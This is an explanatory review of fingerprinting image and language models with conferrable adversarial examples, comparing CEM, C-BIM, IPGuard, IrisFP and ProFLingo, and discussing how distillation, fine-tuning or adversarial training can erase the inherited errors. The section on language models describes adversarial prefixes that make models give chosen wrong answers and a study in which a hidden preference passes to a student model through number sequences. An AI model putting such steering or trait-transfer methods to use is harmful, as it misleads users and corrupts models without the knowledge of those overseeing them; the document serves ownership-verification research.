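The owner of a source model M first trains 18 surrogates and 18 reference models, then searches for an altered image with a high conferrability score. A gradient search cannot use this score directly because the score depends on how many models label the image "dog", and that number stays the same as a pixel value changes until a model switches its label. CEM therefore uses the probabilities that the networks assign to each label, which change smoothly.

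For an altered image x′, the method averages the outputs of the 18 surrogates and converts the average into one probability per class, Surr(x′). It does the same with the 18 reference models to get Ref(x′). At each step it also applies dropout, which sets a random 30% of the models' outputs to zero, so that the search cannot rely too heavily on any one model. It then gives every class t a score:

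E(x′)ₜ = softmax[ Surr(x′)ₜ · (1 − Ref(x′)ₜ) ]

The product has the same form as the conferrability score, with average probabilities in place of transfer rates. The softmax function rescales the products so that they add up to 1, without changing their order. The table shows the products for an altered cat image when there are only three classes.

| Class | Surrogates' average | Reference models' average | Product |
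|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Frog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

"Dog" has the highest product because the surrogates give it a high probability and the reference models mostly don't. On the unaltered photograph, both groups might give "cat" a probability of 0.95. The product for "cat" would be only 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and the products for the other classes would be no higher.

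The search alters the image to minimise a loss with three terms:

L(x, x′) = α · H(1, maxₜ E(x′)ₜ) − β · H(M(x), M(x′)) + γ · H(M(x′), Surr(x′))

Here x is the original image, and H is the cross-entropy, which is large when its second argument gives a low probability to whatever has high probability under its first argument. Lukas and colleagues set the term weights α, β and γ to 1.

The first term equals −log of the highest class score, so it shrinks as that score grows, whichever class has it. The owner therefore doesn't need to choose a target label in advance.

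The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the source model's prediction moves away from its prediction for the original photograph. Without this term, the search could end at an image that the source and its surrogates correctly label "cat" while the reference models label it "dog". Such an image can have a high class score for "cat" even though the source model has made no mistake that a copy could inherit.

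The third term keeps the surrogates' average prediction close to the source model's. Otherwise the surrogates might predict "dog" while the source model predicts "frog", and the owner would record a target label that few copies predict.

After each step, CEM clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. When the search ends, the owner keeps only examples with a conferrability score of at least 0.95 on the 36 models, which in practice means a perfect score.

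### C-BIM and ordinary attacks

The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign step in small increments. C-BIM adapts this method to search using both groups of models. Lukas and colleagues used CINIC, a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, to compare C-BIM with ordinary attacks.

The last column of the table is calculated rather than reported. It is the conferrability score divided by one minus the reference models' transfer rate. This quotient equals the surrogates' transfer rate if the two rates vary independently from one example to the next.

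| Attack | Reference models giving the target label | Conferrability score | Implied share of surrogates giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 11% | 0.10 | About 11% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 86.4% | 0.115 | About 85% |
| C-BIM | 49.2% | 0.469 | About 92% |

Neither ordinary attack appears to work better on copies than on other models, so an owner who used either one without further selection would learn almost nothing about where a suspect model came from.

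C-BIM examples fooled a large majority of surrogates and about half of the reference models. Most of the improvement over the Carlini-Wagner attack came from lower transfer to the reference models, which fell by 37 percentage points. The implied transfer rate to surrogates rose by only about 8 points. Nakkiran obtained a similar result by penalising transfer to ten other networks, except that C-BIM examples also transfer to surrogates.

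### Scores on new models

Lukas and colleagues tested CEM on CIFAR-10 with five surrogates and five reference models that they had not used in the search. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest perturbation budgets.

| Perturbation budget | Surrogates giving the target label | Reference models giving the target label | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
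| 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Neither score is close to 1. At the smaller budget, a surrogate is about twice as likely as an independently trained model to give the target label (0.85 compared with 0.42). For an owner who initially considers theft and independent training equally likely, one matching answer raises the probability of theft to 67% at the smaller budget, but only to 57% at the larger one.

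A mismatched answer can be more informative than a match. At the larger budget, only 2% of answers from surrogates don't match, compared with 25% from reference models, so a single mismatch lowers the probability of theft from 50% to about 7%. At the smaller budget, a mismatch lowers it to about 21%. The conferrability score does not capture this information. It halves between the two budgets, which overstates how much usefulness the owner loses.

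The reference models gave the target label surprisingly often, on 42% of the examples at the smaller budget and 75% at the larger one. Random guessing among ten labels would match it 10% of the time. Ordinary mistakes would match it even less often, because a correct classification never matches the target label and a model as accurate as the source mislabels only about one in ten ordinary photographs. Most of the agreement must therefore come from the alterations, which also work on independently trained models.

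Lukas and colleagues used a confusion matrix, which shows how often images of each class receive each label, to see which mistakes the models share. The wrong labels are concentrated in pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, including in independently trained models. When the alteration weakens the evidence for "cat", a reference model that makes a mistake will often make the same one as the source model.

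Balancing the target labels doesn't solve this problem, because a fingerprint could use each of the ten labels equally often and still consist entirely of easy confusions, such as cats labelled "dog" and dogs labelled "cat". The owner could instead keep only examples with unlikely labels, such as cats labelled "truck". Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples with such distant labels rarely transfer between independently trained ImageNet networks. But the owner would still have to check that surrogates repeat these errors, since they may also be less likely to learn unusual ones.

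### The gap between models in the search and new models

Scores on the models used in the search are much higher, as the results in the February 2020 version show.

| Models tested | Surrogates giving the target label | Reference models giving the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the search | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| New | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.30 to 0.68 |

The perfect result in the first row is not evidence that the method works, because the search and the filter select for it.

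The gap between the original models and new ones is at most 9 percentage points for surrogates but at least 30 for reference models. This is probably because all surrogates have a common origin. If 18 models derived from M repeat one of its errors, a nineteenth probably will too, because it is also fitted to M. The 18 reference models have no common origin that would make them all resist the alteration. Each may classify the image correctly for a different reason, such as a small difference in where its boundary lies, and a new reference model may have its boundary elsewhere.

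The search still reduces transfer to new reference models. In the CINIC comparison, Carlini-Wagner examples fooled 86.4% of reference models and C-BIM examples fooled 49.2%, while C-BIM reduced the rate to zero on the models used in the search. A little under half of that reduction carried over to new models. Training more reference models, with more varied architectures, might carry over more of it, because the owner would keep an example only if it failed to fool a wider range of models. Each additional model would also make the search require more computation.

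### Why the two versions disagree about larger budgets

The 2021 version reports that conferrability falls as the perturbation budget grows, whereas the 2020 version reports that it rises. Both trends can hold if the score first rises and then falls with distance, as in the earlier example of a single line through the input space, and the two experiments cover different parts of that curve. In the 2021 experiment, 85% of surrogates already gave the target label at the smallest budget. That share had little room to grow, so a larger budget mostly fooled more reference models.

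But the experiments also differ in their attacks, their data and perhaps the meaning of ε. CEM's second term may explain part of the fall. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the search can keep lowering the loss by making the source model more certain that the image is not a cat. A larger budget allows more of this, and the image may end up so deep in the "dog" region that independently trained models also classify it as a dog. The first term counteracts this by penalising agreement by the reference models, but the second may outweigh it.

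The 2020 comparison used CINIC, and the 2021 scores come from CIFAR-10. CINIC has the same ten classes, but its photographs come from two sources, so independently trained models may differ more from one another near its images.

The budgets may not be comparable because of input scaling. If ε applies to rescaled pixel values in the 2021 experiments but to values from 0 to 1 in the 2020 ones, the same ε allows changes that differ in size almost fourfold.

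At the nominal budget of 0.15, C-BIM scored 0.469 on CINIC and CEM scored 0.24 on CIFAR-10. All three differences could contribute to this gap, so it does not show that the older method is better. An owner should instead measure the agreement of new surrogates and new reference models at several budgets, using their own data and scaling. The owner also needs a separate agreement threshold for each budget. A threshold of 70% would fall well between the surrogates and the reference models at a budget of 0.01, but at 0.15 it would be below the reference models' average agreement.

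### How a set of weak examples can identify a copy

A fingerprint made of many partly conferrable examples can separate copies well from independently trained models. Suppose a fingerprint has 100 inputs and a model matches each one independently, with the probability measured for its type at a budget of 0.01. Surrogates would then match 85 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, and reference models would match 42, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A threshold of 67 is about five standard deviations from both averages, so errors would be extremely rare.

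At a budget of 0.15, surrogates match 98 inputs on average and reference models match 75. The best threshold, about 92, is still about four standard deviations from both averages. The conferrability score has halved, but this distance has shrunk by only about a fifth.

In a test with 100 inputs and ten models that they had not used in the search, Lukas and colleagues confirmed that a set of inputs can distinguish surrogates, which are copies of the source model, from reference models, which are not. They measured this with the ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of surrogates caught against the share of reference models wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate agrees with the source more often than a randomly chosen reference model does. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every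 surrogate agrees with the source more often than every reference model does.

CEM reached an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for *IPGuard* (2019), an earlier fingerprinting method that uses points near the source model's decision boundary. Examples with modest scores can therefore produce a perfect ranking when the owner combines them.

The number of models tested limits what the perfect AUC can show. If a threshold classifies ten models of one kind correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for that kind is 26%. With five models, it is 45%. These limits depend on the number of models, so adding inputs to the fingerprint does not lower them.

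The calculation with standard deviations also assumes that all surrogates share one underlying match rate and all reference models share another. But some architectures are easier to fool than others. Suppose an honest competitor's model gives the target label to 65% of adversarial examples, while a thief's copy, trained with a more resistant architecture, does so for only 60%. A longer fingerprint would measure both rates more precisely, but the honest model's rate would still be higher, so no threshold could classify both models correctly.

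### Retests with more architectures

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, tested fingerprints on several architectures, so their results show this variation. For each of four architectures (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet), they trained five independent models and, for each extraction method, five copies of the source model. The owner and the thief each had half of the training images. In one extraction method the thief saw only the source model's labels, and in the other the thief also saw its probabilities.

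*Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) repeats the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet results and adds KDEF, a collection of photographs of faces showing different emotions. The Tiny-ImageNet experiment used 100 classes. The table gives the AUC for extracted copies.

| Dataset | What the thief saw | Conferrable examples | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 0.83 | 0.81 |
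| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Labels | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Probabilities | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| KDEF | Labels | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| KDEF | Probabilities | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Conferrable examples did better than IPGuard in every row, which Guan and colleagues attribute mainly to the conferrability score. But the advantage on CIFAR-10 was much smaller than in the original test. An AUC of 0.83 means that in about one in six pairs of a copy and an independently trained model, the independent model agreed with the source more often than the copy did. Both methods did much better on fine-tuned copies than on extracted ones.

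Despite the lower AUC, copies trained on labels from the CIFAR-10 model differed from independent models in average agreement. A statistical test gave a p-value of about 0.00008, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two groups had the same average. But an owner has to judge one suspect at a time, and the agreement of individual models overlapped between the two groups.

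Guan and colleagues found that success rates varied considerably between architectures. They suggest this is because some architectures are more robust than others, so a copy with a robust architecture may be fooled less often than an independent model with a more vulnerable one. A longer fingerprint doesn't help in that case.

*Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* uses a fixed threshold, set at the highest agreement found among four independent models. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged models that really are copies) with recall (the share of copies that the test flags). On CIFAR-10, conferrable examples had an F1 score of 0.36 for copies trained on labels and 0.47 for copies trained on probabilities. If the test made no false accusations, these scores would mean that it caught only about 22% and 31% of the copies. A single independent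 model with unusually high agreement can cause this by raising the threshold above the agreement of most copies. On Tiny-ImageNet, where copies and independent models overlapped less, the F1 score was 0.93 for both types of copy.

The better results on Tiny-ImageNet fit the explanation based on easy confusions. With 100 classes, there are more possible wrong labels, so two models are less likely to agree on one by accident. However, the experiments do not isolate the effect of the number of classes, and IPGuard also did well on this dataset.

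Both retests come from a group proposing a rival method, which checks whether a suspect model gives similar outputs for the same pairs of inputs as the original model does. That method achieved an AUC of 1.00 on extracted CIFAR-10 copies. Researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with, so the retests may understate how well conferrable examples can work. For the same reason, the 0.63 that Lukas and colleagues report for IPGuard may also be too low, and IPGuard did better in most of the retests.

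One experiment in the face recognition paper keeps the conferrable examples but replaces label matching with the rival pairwise comparison. On KDEF, this raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.86 for copies trained on labels but changed it little for copies trained on probabilities, from 0.82 to 0.80. Some copies evidently retain a relationship to the source that counting target labels does not detect.

Conferrable examples also take a long time to produce. Guan and colleagues took about seven hours (25,537 seconds) to train the necessary models and create the fingerprint on CIFAR-10, compared with under eight minutes for IPGuard. They expect the process to take longer on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

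### Selecting for separation directly

Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, retain the idea of selecting fingerprints with one pool of derived models and another of independent models, but they replace the conferrability score. Each of their fingerprints consists of an altered image and several slightly different variants, each with its own target label. For every model in the two pools, they compute the share of these images that receive the source model's labels. They then rate the fingerprint by a standard measure of separation, Cohen's d:

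d = (μ_V − μ_I) / √((σ_V² + σ_I²) / 2)

Here μ_V and μ_I are the average match rates of the derived and independent models, and σ_V and σ_I are the standard deviations within each pool. A fingerprint that matches an average of half the images in both pools gets a d of 0, whereas an example that fools half of each group gets a conferrability score of 0.25. Cohen's d also falls when models within a pool differ widely, so it penalises the variation between architectures that caused problems in the retests. Geng and colleagues keep the fingerprints with the highest d and give each one its own threshold.

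Geng and colleagues use both modified copies and independent models to construct fingerprints, and present this as a remedy for earlier methods that considered neither. That criticism doesn't apply to Lukas and colleagues, whose searches used both from 2020 onwards. The larger advance is in the testing, where Geng and colleagues used 120 derived models for each protected model, compared with ten models in the 2021 verification test.

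In one of the larger recent comparisons, Yang and colleagues tested their fingerprinting method on 120 new independent models and compared it with six others, including IPGuard but not CEM. The main evidence on how CEM performs across architectures is therefore still the retests by Guan and co-authors, which used 20 independent models.

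## Which kinds of descent pass errors on

A copy can acquire its source model's errors through shared weights, as in fine-tuning and pruning, or through the source's outputs, as in distillation and extraction. A thief can also do both by fine-tuning stolen weights on labels from the source.

### Errors that a copy learns from labels

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) measures which of a teacher network's answers a student network adopts. In most of its experiments, the student had the teacher's architecture and learned from a mix of true labels and the teacher's probabilities. Comparison networks learned from true labels alone, or from true labels mixed with equal probabilities for every class. The paper reports how much more often the students agreed with the teacher than the best comparison network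 did, separately for inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong.

Where distillation had a substantial effect, it raised agreement more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. This is partly because the comparison networks already share most of the teacher's right answers, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. But the owner of a source model needs this extra agreement on wrong answers.

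The effect depended heavily on how well the teacher fitted its training data. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, one group of teachers got 99.98% of their training images right, and their students' agreement on wrong answers rose by only about 0.2 percentage points. Other teachers, trained on randomly altered versions of the same photographs, got 84% right, and their students' agreement rose by about 12 points.

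The loss function explains why. When the teacher's probabilities enter the loss unsoftened, the gradient derived by Mason-Williams and colleagues pulls the student towards these probabilities:

target for class k = (1 − α) · yₖ + α · pₖ

Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, pₖ is the teacher's probability for class k, and α is the weight on the teacher's output. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, the teacher outputs probabilities of 30% for "cat" and 70% for "dog".

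| Weight on the teacher (α) | Target for "cat" | Target for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The student learns the error only if α is above about 0.71, because below that value the true label outweighs the teacher's mistake. If the teacher assigns nearly 100% probability to the correct class on every training image, the targets are practically the true labels whatever α is, and the student gets almost no information about the errors the teacher would make on other images.

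An experiment with a planted error shows the same dependence on α. The researchers replaced "the" with "tha" throughout a Shakespeare text and trained a small language model on it. This teacher completed prompts containing "th" with "tha" 454 times. Students trained with α = 0.9 made this error 436 times on average, compared with 199 at α = 0.5 and 106 at α = 0.1. Networks trained without the teacher also made it about 106 times, so the planted error did not pass to students at α = 0.1.

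Smaller students copied fewer of the teacher's errors. When the researchers increased the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's in the same kind of language model, the extra agreement on right answers grew about 2.4-fold, while the extra agreement on wrong answers grew more than fivefold. A thief who distils a model into a much smaller one may therefore fail to copy many of its errors.

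These experiments used ordinary test inputs rather than adversarial examples, and the effect on images was often marginal. A ResNet-18 distilled from a larger ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet was barely more similar to its teacher than the comparison networks were.

### How labels fix a boundary between the images

A surrogate can only learn to mislabel an altered cat from the labels of other images. Suppose images vary along a single scale from 0 to 1. People see a cat below 0.5 and a dog above it, but the source model switches to "dog" at 0.4. If the thief has the source's labels for images at 0.395 and 0.405, a surrogate that fits both must switch between them. A reference model that fits the true labels switches near 0.5. The source and the surrogate both label an image at 0.45 "dog", while the reference model labels it "cat", even though none of the three models was trained on it.

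In a space of 3,072 dimensions, even millions of photographs leave large gaps, and many different boundaries through those gaps fit the same labels. A surrogate's architecture and training, as well as its source model, affect where its boundary runs in a gap.

A thief who sees the source's probabilities can locate a boundary from farther away. Suppose the source classifies two images correctly and confidently, giving "dog" a probability of 4.7% at 0.1 on the scale and 11.9% at 0.2. The log-odds are −3 and −2, a rise of 1 for every 0.1. If they keep rising in a straight line, they reach 0 at 0.4, where the two labels tie.

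### From exact copies to ordinary ones

Jagielski and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this idea to networks with one hidden layer. Its units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the network's scores change linearly except where a unit switches on or off. They located these switching points and used them to compute the weights almost exactly. They copied handwritten-digit networks with 50,000 to 400,000 parameters this way, and 100% of the adversarial examples they made on the copies also fooled the originals.

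Adversarial examples should transfer completely between networks that compute the same function, but this extraction needs the network's raw scores at very high precision and fails if the owner returns only labels. The researchers also did not test the examples on independently trained networks, so the 100% is a transfer rate between a model and its copy. Some of the examples might have fooled any network trained for the task.

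Copies made by training resemble their source much less closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a CIFAR-100 network into a student with an identical architecture. The student could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly, but it agreed with the teacher on about 77% of test images. On the training images, agreement was only 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Later work has not removed the gap. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which varied the amount of training data, agreement on test images never reached 100%.

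The choice of training images makes some difference. Stanton and colleagues also trained teachers on half of the CIFAR-100 images, then distilled some students on that half and others on the remaining half. Students given images new to the teacher agreed with it more often on test images but were less accurate. This fits the TinyImageNet result, since a teacher's answers on new images reveal more of its errors.

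Someone who steals a model has little reason to notice that the copy matches the original poorly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made small language models agree more with their teachers, but that this agreement was only weakly related to how well they performed.

Copies agree even less on adversarial examples. When Jagielski and colleagues trained ten copies on the same answers from one source, the copies agreed on about 93% of ordinary clothing images but only 65% to 74% of adversarial ones. If two copies agree on 67% of the adversarial examples, they can both match the source on at most that 67%, and at most one of them can match it on each of the rest, so their average match rate is at most about 84%.

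This disagreement limits how many adversarial examples a copy shares with its source, but the owner needs only some of them for a fingerprint. The owner keeps only the examples that all of their own surrogates share, so a new surrogate can match the source on nearly the whole fingerprint and still differ from it on many other adversarial examples.

### What shared weights add

A copy that starts from the source's trained weights can match it far more closely. Stanton and colleagues initialized students with a mixture of the teacher's trained weights and random weights. When the teacher's weights made up 37.5% or more of the mixture, the student converged to the teacher's solution and agreed with it on nearly all the training images. At 25% or less, the student converged to a different solution and disagreed with the teacher on many images. Starting the student from the teacher's own initial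 random weights did not affect agreement.

Copied weights can also pass on behaviour to a network built for a different task. In transfer learning, developers take the early layers of a trained network and add new final layers for their own task. If F is the copied layers and C is the new ones, the new network computes C(F(x)), so two images x and x′ with F(x′) = F(x) get the same label, whatever C is.

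Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, identified which teacher model a student was built from. They took a photograph and searched for a synthetic image that produces nearly the same features in the teacher's early layers. A student built on those layers will probably give both images the same label, even if the teacher never used that label. The method also works when developers fine-tune the copied layers, as long as the features change little.

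This kind of inheritance is broader than conferrability. A network that recognises road signs cannot output the label "dog", so no example with that target label can be conferrable to it, but it may still confuse the same pairs of images. The synthetic images also start from plain grey rather than a photograph and have no perturbation budget, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

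### Errors that survived and errors that did not

The original experiments on conferrable examples covered both channels. The table gives results from the February 2020 version for new models trained on 100 classes of small ImageNet photographs. The source model was a ResNet20, and the surrogates learned from its labels.

| Architecture | Fingerprint agreement, surrogates | Fingerprint agreement, reference models |
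|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 96% to 98% | 44% to 50% |
| ResNet56 | 98% to 100% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 82% to 98% | 38% to 56% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96% to 98% | 58% to 64% |
| VGG19 | 76% | 28% to 40% |

Training on labels alone passed on most of these errors, even to models with other architectures. Surrogates agreed with the source on 76% to 100% of the fingerprint. For the reference models, the midpoints ranged from 34% for VGG19 to 61% for MobileNetV2.

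VGG19 had the lowest agreement in both columns. A VGG19 surrogate's agreement with the source is only 12 points higher than that of the most similar MobileNetV2 reference model, but 36 points higher than that of the most similar VGG19 reference model. An owner who can find out a suspect model's architecture should therefore compare the suspect with reference models that have the same architecture.

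Fine-tuned models kept all the errors. Even when Lukas and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights before further training, agreement was 98% on the CINIC dataset and 82% to 100% on ImageNet. But they fine-tuned on labels from the source, so these copies inherited errors through both the weights and the labels. The results do not show how long the errors would last if a thief fine-tuned on true labels. The January 2021 version reports that pruned models also keep the errors.

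Accuracy cannot fully explain how often a surrogate agrees with its source, although Lukas and colleagues attribute lower agreement to lower accuracy. One surrogate for the ImageNet task, trained on photographs of objects from other classes, was only 47.4% accurate but agreed with the source on 98% of the fingerprint. Another, trained on answers with added random noise, was slightly more accurate at 49.8% but agreed on only 73%. Photographs that belong to none of the source's classes have no correct label, so the labels the source gives them may be especially informative about its own boundaries. Adding noise to the source's answers partly hides that information.

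Agreement also fell as the thief mixed in true labels, though not steadily. When 5% of the labels were true, surrogates agreed on 97% of the fingerprint for both datasets. When 40% were true, they agreed on 87% for CINIC and 83% for the ImageNet photographs.

Replacing the source's labels with true labels changes the training data only where the source is wrong. The source's test accuracy was 77% on CINIC, so replacing 40% of its labels would change about 9% of all labels (0.4 × 0.23). On the ImageNet photographs, its accuracy was 55.7%, so the same replacement would change about 18%. This larger change may explain why agreement fell more on the ImageNet photographs.

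Adversarial training from scratch was one of two kinds of copying that removed the errors in the 2021 experiments. A surrogate trained this way agreed with the source on only 15% of the fingerprint, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. In the 2020 experiments, however, copies fine-tuned on adversarial examples agreed on 100%.

The difference probably comes from how far each method moves the boundary. A network adversarially trained from the start learns each photograph's class from the source's labels, but its boundary forms much farther out than the source's, so the altered cat stays on the "cat" side. The fine-tuned copies started with the source's boundary, and training on only 1,000 adversarial examples may have moved it very little. The two versions also used different datasets and search methods, and neither measured where the boundaries lay.

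The other method was transfer learning with the owner's training data. The errors survived transfer learning only if the thief did not have that data. The TinyImageNet experiment suggests this is because a source model labels almost all of its own training images correctly, so its labels contain few errors for a copy to learn. If the thief also starts from somebody else's pretrained weights, neither the labels nor the weights provide much information about the source's boundary.

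### Who counts as a descendant

Lukas and colleagues define a surrogate of the source model M recursively, as any model that descends from M directly or through other surrogates. This definition depends only on a model's history, while the model's errors depend on how much of M's decision boundary it retains. In borderline cases, a model can therefore count as a surrogate but share few of M's errors.

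Suppose a company trains a model on 95% true labels and 5% labels from M. The model is not a reference model, because the company used M. It counts as a surrogate, because the definition sets no minimum amount of copying. But its boundary may hardly differ from that of a reference model. On the ImageNet photographs, agreement was 83% when 40% of the labels were true, and 44% to 50% for ResNet20 models trained entirely on true labels. Agreement must drop somewhere between 40% and 100% true labels, so a fingerprint could fail to flag the company's model even though it is formally a surrogate.

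In the second case, two models share a common ancestor. Suppose two companies download the same public model P and fine-tune it separately on true labels for the same task, one producing M and the other N. Neither company used the other's model, so N meets the definition of a reference model for M rather than a surrogate, even though both models started from the same weights.

| Origin of the error | P | M | Copies of M | N |
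|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already present in P | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arose while the company fine-tuned M | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The table assumes that fine-tuning leaves P's errors intact. The errors in the first row can be conferrable for the owner of P, because M and N are both surrogates of P. An owner of M who relied on the same errors would wrongly identify N as a copy of M. Only the errors in the second row can show that a model descends from M.

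Conferrability is relative to a particular source model. If an owner built their model on a public one, the reference models should include other models fine-tuned from that public model.

### Language models

For a language model, the factually correct answer can serve as ground truth. In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply conferrable examples to questions such as "Where does the sun rise?" They search for a prefix to the question that makes the source model give a chosen wrong answer, such as "north". The prefix contains 32 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

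Text can mislead a model through its meaning, which image noise usually cannot do. If the added string were an instruction to pretend that the sun rises in the north, unrelated models would also reasonably answer "north". Jin and colleagues therefore built the strings from word fragments and excluded the wrong answer's key word. They made 50 such prompts for each of two source models and counted how often other models gave the chosen answers.

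| Models tested | Prompts made on Llama-2-7b | Prompts made on Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models fine-tuned from the source | 18% to 58% | 14% to 32% |
| Eight unrelated models | 0% to 4% | 0% to 4% |

The fine-tuned models gave the chosen answers less than half the time, but unrelated models almost never gave them. For Llama-2-7b, the average rates were about 40% and 2.5%. If the two rates vary independently between prompts, the average conferrability score is about 0.39, lower than the 0.49 that Lukas and colleagues measured for images at their smallest budget. But a matching answer is much stronger evidence of descent than a match on those images, because it is about 16 times as likely from a fine-tuned model as from an unrelated one, compared with about twice as likely for the images.

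Fine-tuning removed many of the errors quickly and others more slowly. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b themselves, the share of chosen answers fell from 96% to 62% after 800 training examples. It fell much more slowly after 40,000 examples, and its lowest value over 240,000 examples was 24%. They chose settings that change the weights strongly, so gentler fine-tuning might leave more of the errors in place.

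Fine-tuned models also inherit weaknesses to attacks not designed as fingerprints. Jin and colleagues tested prompts made with GCG, a standard method for generating adversarial text. Fine-tuned descendants of Llama-2-7b gave the chosen answer 20% to 68% of the time, and unrelated models gave it 4% to 16% of the time. The GCG prompts carried over to descendants about as well as the prompts designed as fingerprints, but they separated descendants from unrelated models less clearly.

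Several models in the study test the recursive definition. Starling-LM-7B-alpha was fine-tuned from a model that was itself fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1. It still gave 20% of the chosen answers, so some of the errors persisted through two rounds of fine-tuning.

By contrast, the instruction-following version of CodeLlama gave only 6% of the chosen answers, barely more than unrelated models. CodeLlama's developers reputedly started from Llama-2 and trained it on more than 500 billion further tokens. Jin and colleagues classify it as a member of the same family rather than a fine-tuned model because this additional training was so extensive. If it did start from Llama-2's weights, it is a surrogate under the recursive definition, but it has lost nearly all the errors these prompts exploit.

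Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave 70% of the answers chosen for version 0.1, more than twice the rate of any fine-tuned model in the test. According to Jin and colleagues, version 0.2 was not fine-tuned from 0.1, and the two probably share answers because their architecture, training process or dataset is similar. They do not consider this a problem, because only the original developer could train such a similar model. But a high rate of shared errors therefore does not prove descent, even when unrelated models share almost none.

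Distillation between language models can also pass on traits that the training text does not mention. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those sequences. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training. It generally did not pick up the preference when the two models came from different base models.

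In that experiment, the training data had no visible connection to the trait, and the models had to start from the same or very similar weights. Lukas and colleagues' image surrogates learned errors from a source with a different architecture, but they were trained on images from the same task or similar ones. Evidently, labels can pass errors between quite different networks when the inputs are relevant to the task. With unrelated inputs, this may happen only between networks that are already similar.

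## Near-boundary points and ordinary mistakes as other signs of descent

The owner of a source model needs dozens of other models to find conferrable examples, because the search depends on which models repeat the source's error. Two other kinds of fingerprint are simpler to select. One uses points at a chosen distance from the source model's decision boundary, and the other uses unaltered photographs that the source model misclassifies. Both rely on copies inheriting the source's boundary or its errors, but neither involves checking whether copies give the same label as the source or whether independently trained models give a different one.

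### How IPGuard places its points

*IPGuard* makes each fingerprint point from a starting image and two labels. Suppose the source model labels the image "cat" and the owner picks "dog" as the other label. Let Z be the score the network computes for each label before turning the scores into probabilities. The method adjusts the pixels to minimise

max(0, Z_cat − Z_dog + k) + max(0, highest other score − Z_cat)

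The first term is zero once "dog" leads "cat" by at least k, and the second is zero once no third label scores above "cat". When both terms are zero, the image lies on the "dog" side of the boundary between the two labels, and a larger k pushes it farther in. With k = 2, the search ends if "dog" scores 8, "cat" 6 and "frog" 5. If "cat" scores 7 instead, the first term is 1 and the search continues. The owner repeats this with new images and labels until there are 100 points, and later counts how many of them a suspect model labels the same way as the source.

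The search is fast because it uses no surrogate or reference models. It also has no perturbation budget and may start from an image of random pixels, so the points it finds are not always adversarial examples.

The experiments compared IPGuard with several ordinary attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. The suspect models were 15 made by fine-tuning, partly retraining or pruning the source, and 80 trained independently. The table shows the worst case for each method.

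| How the method places its points | Lowest agreement among derived models | Highest agreement among independent models |
|---|---|---|
| One step of fixed size (fast gradient sign method) | 74% | 78% |
| Tiny steps, stopping once the label changes | 9% | 3% |
| A chosen score gap past the boundary (IPGuard) | 71% | 9% |

Points just past the boundary are specific to the source but fragile, because a small shift in the boundary changes their labels. In this test, one heavily pruned copy repeated only 9% of the labels. The fast gradient sign method puts its points farther past the boundary, where they survive modification better but are less specific to the source. One independent model repeated 78% of their labels.

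IPGuard's setting k lets the owner choose an intermediate distance from the boundary. As k grows, agreement rises faster among derived models at first, then faster among independent ones. The conferrability score rises and falls with distance for the same reason. The researchers chose the k that best separated the same suspect models they tested, so the results are somewhat optimistic. An owner would also need some derived and independent models to choose k, even though the search for points doesn't use them.

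IPGuard also usually worked better when the owner picked the label to which the source model gave the lowest probability for the starting image. Independent models are less likely to share such a label by accident, just as they are less likely to mistake a cat for a truck than for a dog.

### Why training a new copy defeats IPGuard

The IPGuard experiments included two copies described as retrained, but only their last layer started from random weights, while the other layers started from the source's weights. The researchers did not test extraction, in which a thief trains a new network on the source's outputs, and they suggested that distillation might evade the method.

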